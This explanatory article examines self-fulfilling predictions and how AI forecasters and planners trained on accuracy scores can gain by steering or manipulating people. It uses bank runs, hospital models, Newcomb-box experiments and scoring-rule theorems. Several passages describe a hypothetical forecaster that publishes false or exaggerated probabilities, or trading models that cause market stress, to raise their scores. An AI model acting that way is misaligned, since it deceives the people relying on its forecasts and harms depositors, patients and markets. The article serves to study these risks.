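# AI systems that manipulate people to make their predictions come true

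## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true at least partly because someone made it. People hear the forecast and act on it, and their actions bring about the event. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, but it applies to AI because developers train AI systems to make accurate forecasts and successful plans. A system can do this by modelling the world correctly or by getting people to behave in a way that proves it right.

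The classic example is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a 1948 essay by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, gave the phenomenon its name. It describes an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound, and much of its money is in assets that it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, though they aren't paid until Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No ordinary bank holds enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each person who joins the queue gives the next one more reason to join. The bank soon fails, though it would have survived for many years without the rumour.

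Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" (a false belief about what is going on) that leads people to behave in a new way, which in turn "makes the originally false conception come true". He used the bank as a parable, but his real subject was racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs after the First World War, thousands of Black workers could find little work except as strikebreakers, and the unionists saw this as confirmation. Strikebreaking all but disappeared in industries where Black workers later gained admission to the unions, which Merton took as evidence that the exclusion had caused it. He called the pattern a "reign of error", because whoever made the prophecy can point to events as proof.

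Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes the bank run one depositor at a time. Somebody believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. A neighbour sees this, comes to the same belief and withdraws too, and the next person has two withdrawals as evidence. Biggs explicitly requires that at least some of the people involved get the causation backwards, a condition Merton had left implicit. The depositors think that the bank failed because it was insolvent all along. The condition excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where each driver keeps left because the others do, and everybody understands that this is the only reason.

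Merton's definition requires the initial belief to be false, but it can be hard to tell whether it was. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, for example, it is hard to know whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. A prediction can also be true from the start and still bring about its own fulfilment. King and Mertens (2023) therefore drop the requirement in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. They call a prediction self-fulfilling when somebody finds it credible enough to use and that use brings about the predicted outcome.

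Suppose a bank's loans are so bad that it will close by December whatever anyone says. In March a forecaster predicts that it will close within the year, depositors run, and it closes in April. The prediction was correct before anyone read it, but it also caused the bank to close in April. King and Mertens call this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy, and use "transformative" for cases like the Last National, which would otherwise have survived. They compare the operative kind to a careless bonfire, which is still the cause of a forest burning down even if lightning would have burned it down shortly afterwards. Forecasting systems usually publish probabilities, and a figure of 30 per cent is not false in the way a rumour is, so the wider definition suits them better than Merton's.

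A prediction is self-fulfilling only if it helps bring about the outcome it predicts. An almanac correctly predicts that the sun will rise at 6.14 tomorrow, but the prediction doesn't cause the sunrise. Biggs's test is to change the belief and see whether the outcome changes too. If the almanac had given 7.14 and everyone had believed it, the sun would still have risen at 6.14. Without the rumour about the Last National, however, the bank would not have failed. The test misses operative cases, where the bank closes with or without the rumour, so for those one has to trace what actually caused the closure.

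A prediction can also be self-defeating, making itself less likely to come true, as when a collision alert sounds in two cockpits and the pilots turn away. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". Machine-learning researchers study both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions as performative prediction, in which deploying a predictor changes the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples. If a video site displays a video prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it and fill it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) notes that a near-certain election forecast can also be self-defeating, because the favourite's supporters may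 stay at home.

Whether a forecast makes its outcome more or less likely depends on who reads it and what they can do about it. A warning that a bank is weak may start a run if it reaches depositors, but may prevent the bank's failure if it reaches a supervisor who can find new capital in time.

### Accident, steering and manipulation

Suppose an AI system publishes a weekly forecast of the probability that a particular bank will fail within the year. The bank is in fair health, and without the forecast its chance of failing would be about 5 per cent.

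Suppose a wrong entry in a bank's accounts leads an AI system to estimate a 40 per cent chance that the bank will fail. Newspapers print the figure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. The forecast changed the outcome by accident, because the system based its estimate only on evidence about the bank, not on how depositors would react. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI forecast of recession could similarly harm a whole economy by unsettling investors.

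Bank supervisors already guard against such accidents. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits in American banks, keeps a list of problem banks but does not name them. A commentator in American Banker's *A big bank is in trouble and no one knows which one* explained that naming them could create a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and a run. Until late 2024 the agency published the total assets of the banks on the list. Wolf Street's *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on Problem Bank List* (2025) points out that readers could infer from a sudden jump in that total, such as the one at the end of 2021, that a larger bank had joined. In February 2025 the FDIC stopped publishing the total and gave only the number of banks, 66. According to BauerFinancial's *All New Bank Star-Ratings Now Available*, the agency's Travis Hill gave as reasons that outsiders might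 identify the wrong bank or start a disorderly run, and that supervisors might hesitate to downgrade a bank that the public could then recognise.

Steering means choosing an output for its effect on the outcome. A bank supervisor does this when holding back a downgrade for fear of causing a run, and a forecasting system could do the same. It could predict how depositors and officials would react to each figure it might publish, then publish the one with the most favourable result.

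Steering is often harmless, and sometimes it is the whole purpose of a forecast. The system might publish its real estimate, with the accounts that support it, a week before the bank's shareholders meet, because they will then vote to give the bank more capital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes that doctors use predictions this way when they estimate a patient's risk of a disease so they can prevent it.

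A system can also steer outcomes by manipulating people, which as a working definition means circumventing or exploiting their reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what counts. Suppose a system estimates a 5 per cent chance that a bank will fail but publishes a figure of 90 per cent, in alarming language, late on a Friday when nobody can reach the bank to check. Depositors empty their accounts online over the weekend, and the bank has failed by Monday. The false figure and the timing are manipulative because they take away depositors' means of judging whether to worry. The run alone does not show manipulation, since a depositor who withdraws because she sees others withdrawing may be reasoning well.

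An outsider who sees only the record cannot tell whether the system caused the bank's failure by accident or through manipulation, because in both cases it forecast trouble and the bank failed. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor can influence outcomes and still match them closely enough to pass statistical tests comparing the two. Anyone looking at the data would take it for an excellent predictor that had no influence.

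A system's accuracy can rise even when the system doesn't change. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people chose whether to take one box or two in each of five rounds, and after each round they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI followed a fixed policy. When it always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because participants adapted to it, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed roughly level. To tell whether a forecaster is steering people, one therefore has to know how it selects its outputs.

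### Plans as predictions

A plan resembles a prediction because it describes what will happen if somebody takes certain steps. A plan to save the bank might include the claim that if the government guarantees all deposits on Sunday night, the queues will be gone by Tuesday. Like any other forecast, that claim can turn out right or wrong.

Many plans also depend on belief, as the bank forecast does. The guarantee stops the run only if depositors trust it, and if they do, they leave their money in the bank and the government may never have to pay. Merton had noticed that banks in general depend on trust, and that the Last National stayed in business because its depositors believed it would keep its promises. So a planner can raise a plan's chance of success by finding steps that suit the world as it is, or by influencing the people whose cooperation the plan needs.

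It is possible to influence people openly. A deposit guarantee, like the rule of driving on the left, works because everyone relies on it, and it can still work when everyone knows this. Forecasts are different because, as King and Mertens argue, a "prediction" stops functioning as one once everyone concerned recognises it as merely a means of producing the outcome, and anyone who fulfils a prediction on purpose depends on others not noticing. If they are right, a system that gains by steering people through its forecasts will also tend to gain by hiding the steering.

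A supervisor deciding what to do about the bank might ask for forecasts of what would happen if she rescued it or let a rival buy it. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an adviser optimising for predictive accuracy then has an incentive to manipulate her towards the more predictable action, even if the other is better.

### What it means to train a system on an objective

This can happen even if the system has no wishes and its designers have no bad intentions. Most modern AI systems are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers first choose an objective, a formula that turns the system's output into a score. For the bank forecaster, the score could be a penalty equal to the squared difference between the published probability of failure and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the bank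 fails, a forecast of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01, and a forecast of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.90. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this a very large number of times. Behaviour that improves the score tends to persist even if the developers didn't intend it, because what they meant the score to measure is not part of the calculation.

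When all the examples are in the past, a system cannot improve its score by influencing outcomes. Its output today cannot change whether a bank failed in 2009, so it can only score better by interpreting the evidence better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that supervised learning, the usual way of training a predictor from examples with known answers, assumes that predictions cannot alter the source of the data.

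The assumption fails once developers publish forecasts and train on the outcomes. Suppose they publish forecasts from several versions of the system and, after a year, keep the version with the best record. Some of its successes may be predictions of bank failures that the forecasts caused, and the selection rewards those too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing among saved versions or outputs by their later error creates pressure to steer events. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, consequence-invariant training, in which a predictor may forecast the effects of an action but is not rewarded for causing them.

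Developers commonly score results to train systems that act or make plans, so a system's effects on people can change its score whenever people help to produce the result. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a trading version of this concern in the Bank's April 2025 report, *Financial Stability in Focus*. In a passage that appears in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, the committee warned that models might learn that market stress raises their profits, and then act to make stress more likely. This would be objective-driven manipulation, in which a system learns to manipulate people because doing so raises its score, without any designer intending it. The committee described a possibility, not an observed event, and training may not find such behaviour even if the objective would reward it.

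When does scoring a system for accuracy or success reward it for steering people, and when will a trained system do so? What separates legitimate influence from manipulation? How much can AI systems change what people believe and choose? Can any method of training or oversight remove the incentive to steer people while keeping forecasts and plans useful?

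## How a forecast changes what people do

A forecast changes an outcome only when somebody acts on it. A doctor or police captain may use it to decide how to treat other people, the person it is about may respond to it, or many people may react at once. This can happen even if the forecasting system has no aim. In several of the experiments below, researchers made up the predictions without using a forecasting system.

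### Through a decision-maker

A bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges her more interest, and the higher repayments push her into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives this example and two from hospitals. Some hospitals use a model to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after going home. If the estimate is high, the hospital provides extra follow-up care, which can keep the patient from returning and make the forecast wrong. Other models estimate how likely a patient is to die. If that estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because of it, and the patient then dies as forecast.

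Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still predict well once doctors are using it, so a hospital can't rule out harm by checking the model's accuracy. Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that used to give it to everyone decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the hospital's old records to fit a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken it away from the people it was helping.

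Here is the same case with made-up figures for 200 patients:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at six months when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Model's forecast of survival | 70% | 50% |
| Radiotherapy once the hospital uses the model | Yes | No |
| Alive at six months after the change | 70 | 30 |

Doctors usually judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks survivors above patients who die. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.60. After the change, the figures are 70 of 100 survivors and 70 of 100 deaths,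 which gives an AUC of 0.70. The model's score improved because the gap in survival between the two tumour types widened, even though 20 more patients died.

The proof covers two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. If the treatment never hurts either group, and doctors reserve it for the group with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall. It rises whether the hospital withdraws a useful treatment from the worse-off group or starts giving one to the better-off group, so the hospital cannot tell from a rising AUC alone whether patients were harmed or helped. A hospital that watches only the AUC might also withdraw a model that was saving lives, because the AUC falls when a model leads doctors to start treating the patients most at risk of a heart attack and the treatment works.

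Checking calibration works better here. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a forecast of 50 per cent, about half survive. In the table only 30 of 100 do, so the check would reveal a problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. But they also note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and that the usual advice for a model whose performance drifts is to update it. Updating this model would conceal the harm. Refitted to the new records, it would forecast 30 per cent for fast-growing tumours and match the data perfectly, while doctors following it would still withhold radiotherapy from those patients.

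These are mathematical results, and the team used no patient data. In their simulations with ordinary sizes of treatment effect, the AUC of some harmful models held steady or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. How often this happens in practice is unknown, because real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, and real models use more than one yes-or-no feature. As a safeguard, the team prefers a trial that gives the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

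### Mistakes that leave no trace

Perhaps the best-known experiment with false forecasts is a school study that Rosenthal and Jacobson described in 1968 and that King and Mertens recount. The researchers gave pupils an intelligence test and told teachers that it picked out children who were about to "bloom", but they had chosen these children, about a fifth of the pupils, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more on the same test than their classmates. The forecasts contained no information about the children, so the likely explanation is that the teachers treated them differently. Yet the test would have seemed to work to a teacher who compared the list with the results.

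King and Mertens call this an error without an error signal. A bad forecast normally turns out wrong, which prompts someone to look for the cause, but a self-fulfilling forecast turns out right, so nobody has a reason to look. In their example, three police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, during a month when a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. More officers record more crime, so the forecasts seem accurate and she trusts them more. The second rotates officers through the predicted places without changing how many patrol there. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and realises that something is wrong. The third sends officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress. They record less crime there, so she also sees that the forecasts have failed.

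If the developers then train the next version of the forecasting system on the first captain's records, the system learns the random errors as though they were a real pattern in crime. Holding anyone responsible is also hard, because the developers can say they only predicted crime and the captain can say she only responded to their prediction.

In the first captain's district, the forecasts may have changed only how much crime the police recorded, and a survey of residents could expose the mistake. More careful counting would not help with the cancer forecasts, because the patients really died. To find the error, the hospital needs comparable patients whose doctors did not act on the forecast. Intensive care has the same difficulty. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, which oxygenates the blood outside the body, to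 anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10 per cent. If that rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, ECMO could improve enough to save them without the hospital ever finding out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would help only partly, because it leaves the system less data to learn from.

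### Through the person the forecast is about

People may also change their behaviour because they think a machine has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, by Naito and Shirado, tests this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Naito and Shirado told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, and nothing they did could change what was in the box.

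Taking both boxes always pays $1 more. But a participant who thinks the AI can foresee her choice may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will have put the $3 in it. Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people. In Study 1, 41 per cent took only Box B when an AI had supposedly filled it, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had. In Study 2, 45 per cent did so with the AI, 42 per cent with the AI after first chatting with a chatbot posing as the predictor, and 15.3 per cent with a random generator. When the two studies were pooled, the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). About 43 per cent of people facing the AI gave up that dollar, which would lower average earnings by 10.7 per cent if Box B were always full and by 42.9 per cent if it were always empty.

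The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. The 303 participants in Study 3 considered imaginary situations with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they must choose whether to accept another interview. Across the situations, 26.7 per cent made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction.

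Naito and Shirado think that the AI led people to treat their own choice as evidence of what it had predicted. Their data fit this only loosely. For someone reasoning this way, both options pay $2 on average if the AI is right two-thirds of the time, so she should take only Box B if she thinks it is more accurate than that. Participants in Study 2 put its accuracy at about 62 per cent, and those who took one box gave similar ratings to those who took two. Of the six people quoted in the paper who took only Box B, three were trying to outguess the AI. They expected it to predict the cautious choice of taking both boxes, so they took only Box B, which would be empty if they were right. Some of the effect may therefore be confusion about the game, even though everyone had passed a comprehension check.

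None of the studies used a real predictor. In Study 1, for example, the software always "predicted" Box B alone. The results therefore show how people behave when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. A system with a proven record might have a stronger effect.

In Study 4, a five-round experiment, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent even though its policy was fixed. Naito and Shirado connect the rise to self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two boxes, and in that group Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B got nothing and had an obvious reason to take both next time. In the other group Box B was always full, so people who took it alone got $3 every round and had little reason to switch. People who simply learned from their payoffs would produce the same pattern without deferring to the AI. A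 comparison group with an always-empty box and no predictor could have separated the two explanations, but Study 4 did not include one.

The rise still fits King and Mertens's definition of a self-fulfilling prediction, because the prediction left the box empty and people who found it empty learned to take both. But the prediction worked by changing what people were paid, as the bank's forecast did when it raised the applicant's interest rate, so the rise is weak evidence that people conform to a prediction because they believe it. One result points the other way, since 30.6 per cent of that group still took only Box B in the last round, twice the share under the random generator in Study 2. However, this compares two separate studies, and people who keep choosing only an empty box are contradicting the AI's prediction.

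### When people see an altered prediction

In the first three box studies, people chose without seeing the prediction. The dating site OkCupid tested what happens when people do see one. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, its co-founder Rudder (2014) defended the site's practice of experimenting on its users. Good Morning America's *OkCupid Experimented on Users, Then Blogged About It* reports that the site took pairs whom its algorithm rated a 30 per cent match and told them they were a 90 per cent match. More of them contacted each other. The site also told well-matched pairs that they were bad matches, according to IBTimes UK's *OKCupid Admits Deliberately Mismatching Singles in Psychological Experiment*.

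Reports disagree about whether the false score made people like each other. Good Morning America reported that it did, while Fortune (2014) reported more contact but no change in how often users hit it off. The site's measure cannot settle this because it counted any exchange of at least four messages as a "conversation". Black America Web's *OkCupid Makes Bad Matches As Part Of Experiment* (2014) points out that this does not measure the quality of the exchange. The test does show that a false score can get people to write to each other. If a company then used message counts to judge its matching algorithm, the inflated scores would look accurate.

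People readily believe invented predictions about themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 participants rated fictitious predictions that supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test. They found the AI predictions highly believable, although they had no evidence that the system worked. Participants who believed the astrology predictions more also tended to believe the AI predictions more. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the procedure for a test of this kind. People played an investment game and then read either that they were rational investors who would earn higher returns or that they were impulsive investors who would earn lower returns. The predictions came after the game, so they could not have affected how anyone played it.

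Belief does not always lead to action either. In the trial reported in *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, researchers gave 569 healthy adults advice on preventing type 2 diabetes and also gave two-thirds of them unaltered estimates of their own risk. Eight weeks later, measured physical activity did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial was large enough to detect a moderate effect, and the confidence interval for the genetic estimate excluded an effect of the size the researchers had designed it to detect. People may have acted on a match score but not a risk score because sending a message takes much less effort than exercising for weeks.

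### Through a crowd or market

In a bank run, each depositor reacts both to the forecast and to how she expects other depositors to react. A forecaster who understood this could search for a fixed point, a figure that would still be right after everyone had responded to it.

Crowds often forecast well because people make different mistakes, which cancel out when averaged. If everyone consults similar AI systems, the mistakes may stop cancelling, and many people could make the same mistake at once. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. He asked three since-superseded models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. He concluded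 that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise.

That figure is weaker evidence of shared error than it looks, because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same outcome, which alone makes them correlated. If half the events happened, two people who picked numbers at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he takes those from another study. A fairer comparison would use individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of shared error, since all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

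Spiro tested whether people had picked up such errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when more news comes in. Once he allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it cannot rule one out. Metaculus is also an unlikely place to find people copying AI, because its crowd had little to gain from it: the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

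Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models made errors. Before ChatGPT, people and models tended to err on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas, and afterwards the similarity disappeared. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier similarity suggests that the models learned human errors from their training data. If so, an investor who asks a model to check her hunch may mistake a common error for confirmation. Spiro's forecasters only predicted events, so his study cannot show whether people who share a model's errors would make its mistaken predictions come true.

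### Prediction as power

*What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, summarises the argument of her 2026 book *Prophecy* that predictions about people are often "power plays in disguise". In one of her stories, King Louis XI of France plans to kill an astrologer and asks him how long he will live. The astrologer answers that he will die three days before the king, and the king leaves him alone. Véliz argues that predictions about society tend to make themselves more likely to come true by changing what people expect. She concludes that when predictions about people become more accurate, the predictors are determining what people will do, which she compares to predicting where someone will be tomorrow by putting them in jail. She advises people to be sceptical of predictions and to treat them as invitations to defiance.

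Control makes people predictable, as the jail example shows, but a model can also get better at predicting people because it has better evidence. King and Mertens think that when a social forecast influences events, it ordinarily becomes less likely to come true. In Véliz's own example of defiance, Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier before their 1971 fight. She writes that this spurred Frazier to fight harder than ever and beat him.

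In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of Véliz's book in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen objects that her remedy amounts to opting out of the world. Conservationists and people trying to stop a war have to think about possible futures, and they need some power to change them. The objection is not entirely fair, because Véliz urges readers to build the future they want. But the scepticism she advises works only against predictions that take effect when the people concerned believe them. It can stop a bank run or spoil a false match score, but it does not help a loan applicant who thinks her credit score is nonsense, because she still pays the higher interest rate.

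## Why scoring for accuracy rewards steering the outcome

Statisticians have designed scoring rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting its real belief, assuming the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, the same rules reward the forecaster for making the event more predictable, and usually for publishing a figure it knows to be wrong.

### How a proper scoring rule works

Take again the system that publishes the probability that a bank will fail within the year. Call the published probability p and the true probability q. The quadratic score is one minus the squared error of the forecast. The bank fails with probability q, which costs the forecaster (1−p)², and survives with probability 1−q, which costs it p². The average score is therefore

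S(p,q) = 1 − q(1−p)² − (1−q)p².

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

S(p,q) = 1 − (p−q)² − q(1−q).

The term (p−q)² is the penalty for inaccuracy, and q(1−q) is the penalty for unpredictability. The second penalty is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the odds are even. A forecaster that cannot affect q can reduce only the first penalty, which falls to zero when it publishes p = q. If the bank's true chance of failing is 5 per cent, an honest forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.9525 on average and a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.83.

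A scoring rule is proper if, for any fixed value of q, no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers train large language models to minimize its negative, called cross-entropy loss.

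*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in one of the early papers on the subject.

### When several forecasts would come true

Now let the true probability depend on the forecast, and write f(p) for the chance that the bank fails once the system has published p. The score becomes

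1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster can now gain in two ways, by bringing p closer to f(p) or by moving f(p) towards 0 or 1.

In this notation, a fixed point is a forecast for which f(p) = p. Suppose 0.5 and 0.9 are both fixed points. If the system publishes 50 per cent, some depositors leave and the bank's chance of failing is 50 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, many more leave and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are honest, but the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.91. A forecaster that maximises its score will publish 90 per cent, because a bank that is very likely to fail is easier to predict than one with an even chance of failing.

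Sometimes there is no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50 per cent. In their simplified version, the wave comes if and only if there is no distancing, so every possible forecast is wrong. Under the quadratic score, the best choice is to publish exactly 50 per cent, which doesn't trigger distancing, so the wave is certain to come. At least one fixed point exists if small changes in the forecast only ever cause small changes in the true probability, and there is exactly one if the true probability always moves by less than the forecast does.

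Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how score-maximising forecasters behave in general. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions change that probability to f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecast matches the resulting probability at three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where honest forecasts have quadratic scores of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. Because 0.1 and 0.9 score equally, a forecaster choosing the honest forecast with the highest score has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

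Other strictly proper rules do favour a particular outcome. One example is the quadratic score with one point added whenever the bank run happens. A forecaster that can't influence the bank can't influence the bonus either, so it still gets its best expected score by forecasting honestly, and the rule is still strictly proper. But an honest forecast of 0.1 now scores 1.01 on average and an honest forecast of 0.9 scores 1.81, which gives a forecaster with influence a reason to cause the run. If the point is added when the bank survives instead, that forecaster has a reason to prevent the run.

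Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is always either the lowest or the highest. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast, plotted against the probability, is a strictly convex curve, like the cross-section of a bowl, so its highest value over any range is at one of the ends.

### Why a single fixed point does not help

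One could try to avoid this by using the system only where there is a single fixed point, so that it has nothing to choose between. Suppose f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. The bank's chance of failing is 45 per cent if the system publishes a forecast of zero, and rises by 2.5 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The only fixed point is 0.6.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of unpredictability | Score |
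|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5750 | 0.00563 | 0.24438 | 0.75000 |
| 0.60 | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.76000 |
| 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.76125 |
| 0.70 | 0.6250 | 0.00563 | 0.23438 | 0.76000 |

The forecast that scores best is 65 per cent. It is dishonest, because a forecaster that publishes it knows the true probability will be 61.25 per cent. It also makes the bank more likely to fail than the honest forecast would.

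A small exaggeration raises the forecaster's score because the loss in accuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the exaggeration. Raising the forecast from 60 to 61 per cent loses about 0.00006 in accuracy and gains about 0.0005 in predictability, which is nine times as much. The forecaster scores best by exaggerating until the next small increase would lose as much as it gains.

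The same incentive arises in a betting market. A dealer sells tickets that each pay $1 if the bank fails. The price starts at 50 cents and rises by a cent for every 20 tickets sold. A trader who cannot influence the bank buys until the price matches her estimate of the chance of failure, so the final price equals her estimate. Now suppose that depositors react to the price as they did to the forecast. If she stops at 60 cents, she holds 200 tickets and the bank has a 60 per cent chance of failing. If she buys another 100 tickets, at an average of 62.5 cents, the price reaches 65 cents and the chance of failure rises to 61.25 per cent. Each ticket is then worth 61.25 cents, so she loses $1.25 on the new tickets but gains $2.50 on the 200 she already held. She ends up $1.25 ahead, which is the difference between the two best scores in the table multiplied by 1,000. An honest forecast of 60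 per cent gives the forecaster a stake in the bank's failure, just as the 200 tickets give the trader one.

The direction of the lie depends on how people react. Suppose the forecast is self-defeating, with f(p) = 0.75 − 0.25p, so a higher figure leads officials to do more to save the bank. The fixed point is again 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast is now about 58.3 per cent. Playing down the danger in this way discourages the rescue and raises the chance of failure to 60.4 per cent. If the fixed point were below one half, the forecaster would gain by exaggerating the danger, because that would make survival more certain.

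### The impossibility result

No strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by starting from a world in which every forecast fulfils itself exactly, so that all forecasts are honest. For any probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, some other probability scores higher on average, because an honest forecast's expected score is a strictly convex function of its probability. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 0.8 averages 0.84, while 0.6 averages 0.76. If the world is then changed slightly, so that each true probability lies one-hundredth of the way from the forecast back towards 0.6, only a forecast of 0.6 fulfils itself exactly. A forecast of 0.8 now produces a true probability of 0.798, so it is slightly false, but it still averages about 0.84 and beats the honest forecast.

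A scoring rule must be strictly proper to make honesty the single best policy for a forecaster without influence. But every strictly proper rule rewards dishonesty in some cases where the forecaster has influence, so no rule can guarantee honesty both with and without influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with a separate model, in which strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the world.

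These worlds are common. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best forecast is also a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. At a fixed point, a tiny misreport barely reduces accuracy. Honesty can therefore be best only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the outcome, or if the fixed point lies exactly at the bottom of the curve of honest scores, which is 0.5 for the quadratic score. A function drawn at random will almost never meet either condition exactly. However, the theorem does not establish how large the misreport will be, and an error of a thousandth of a percentage point would satisfy it.

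### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove upper limits on the error, which depend mainly on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. Let L be the steepest slope of f, so that L = 0.25 means a 10-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most 2.5 points. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast differs from the true probability by at most L times that forecast's distance from 0.5, and so by at most L/2. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is at most about 0.22L. When L = 0.25, the limits are 12.5 points for the quadratic score and a little under 6 for the logarithmic score.

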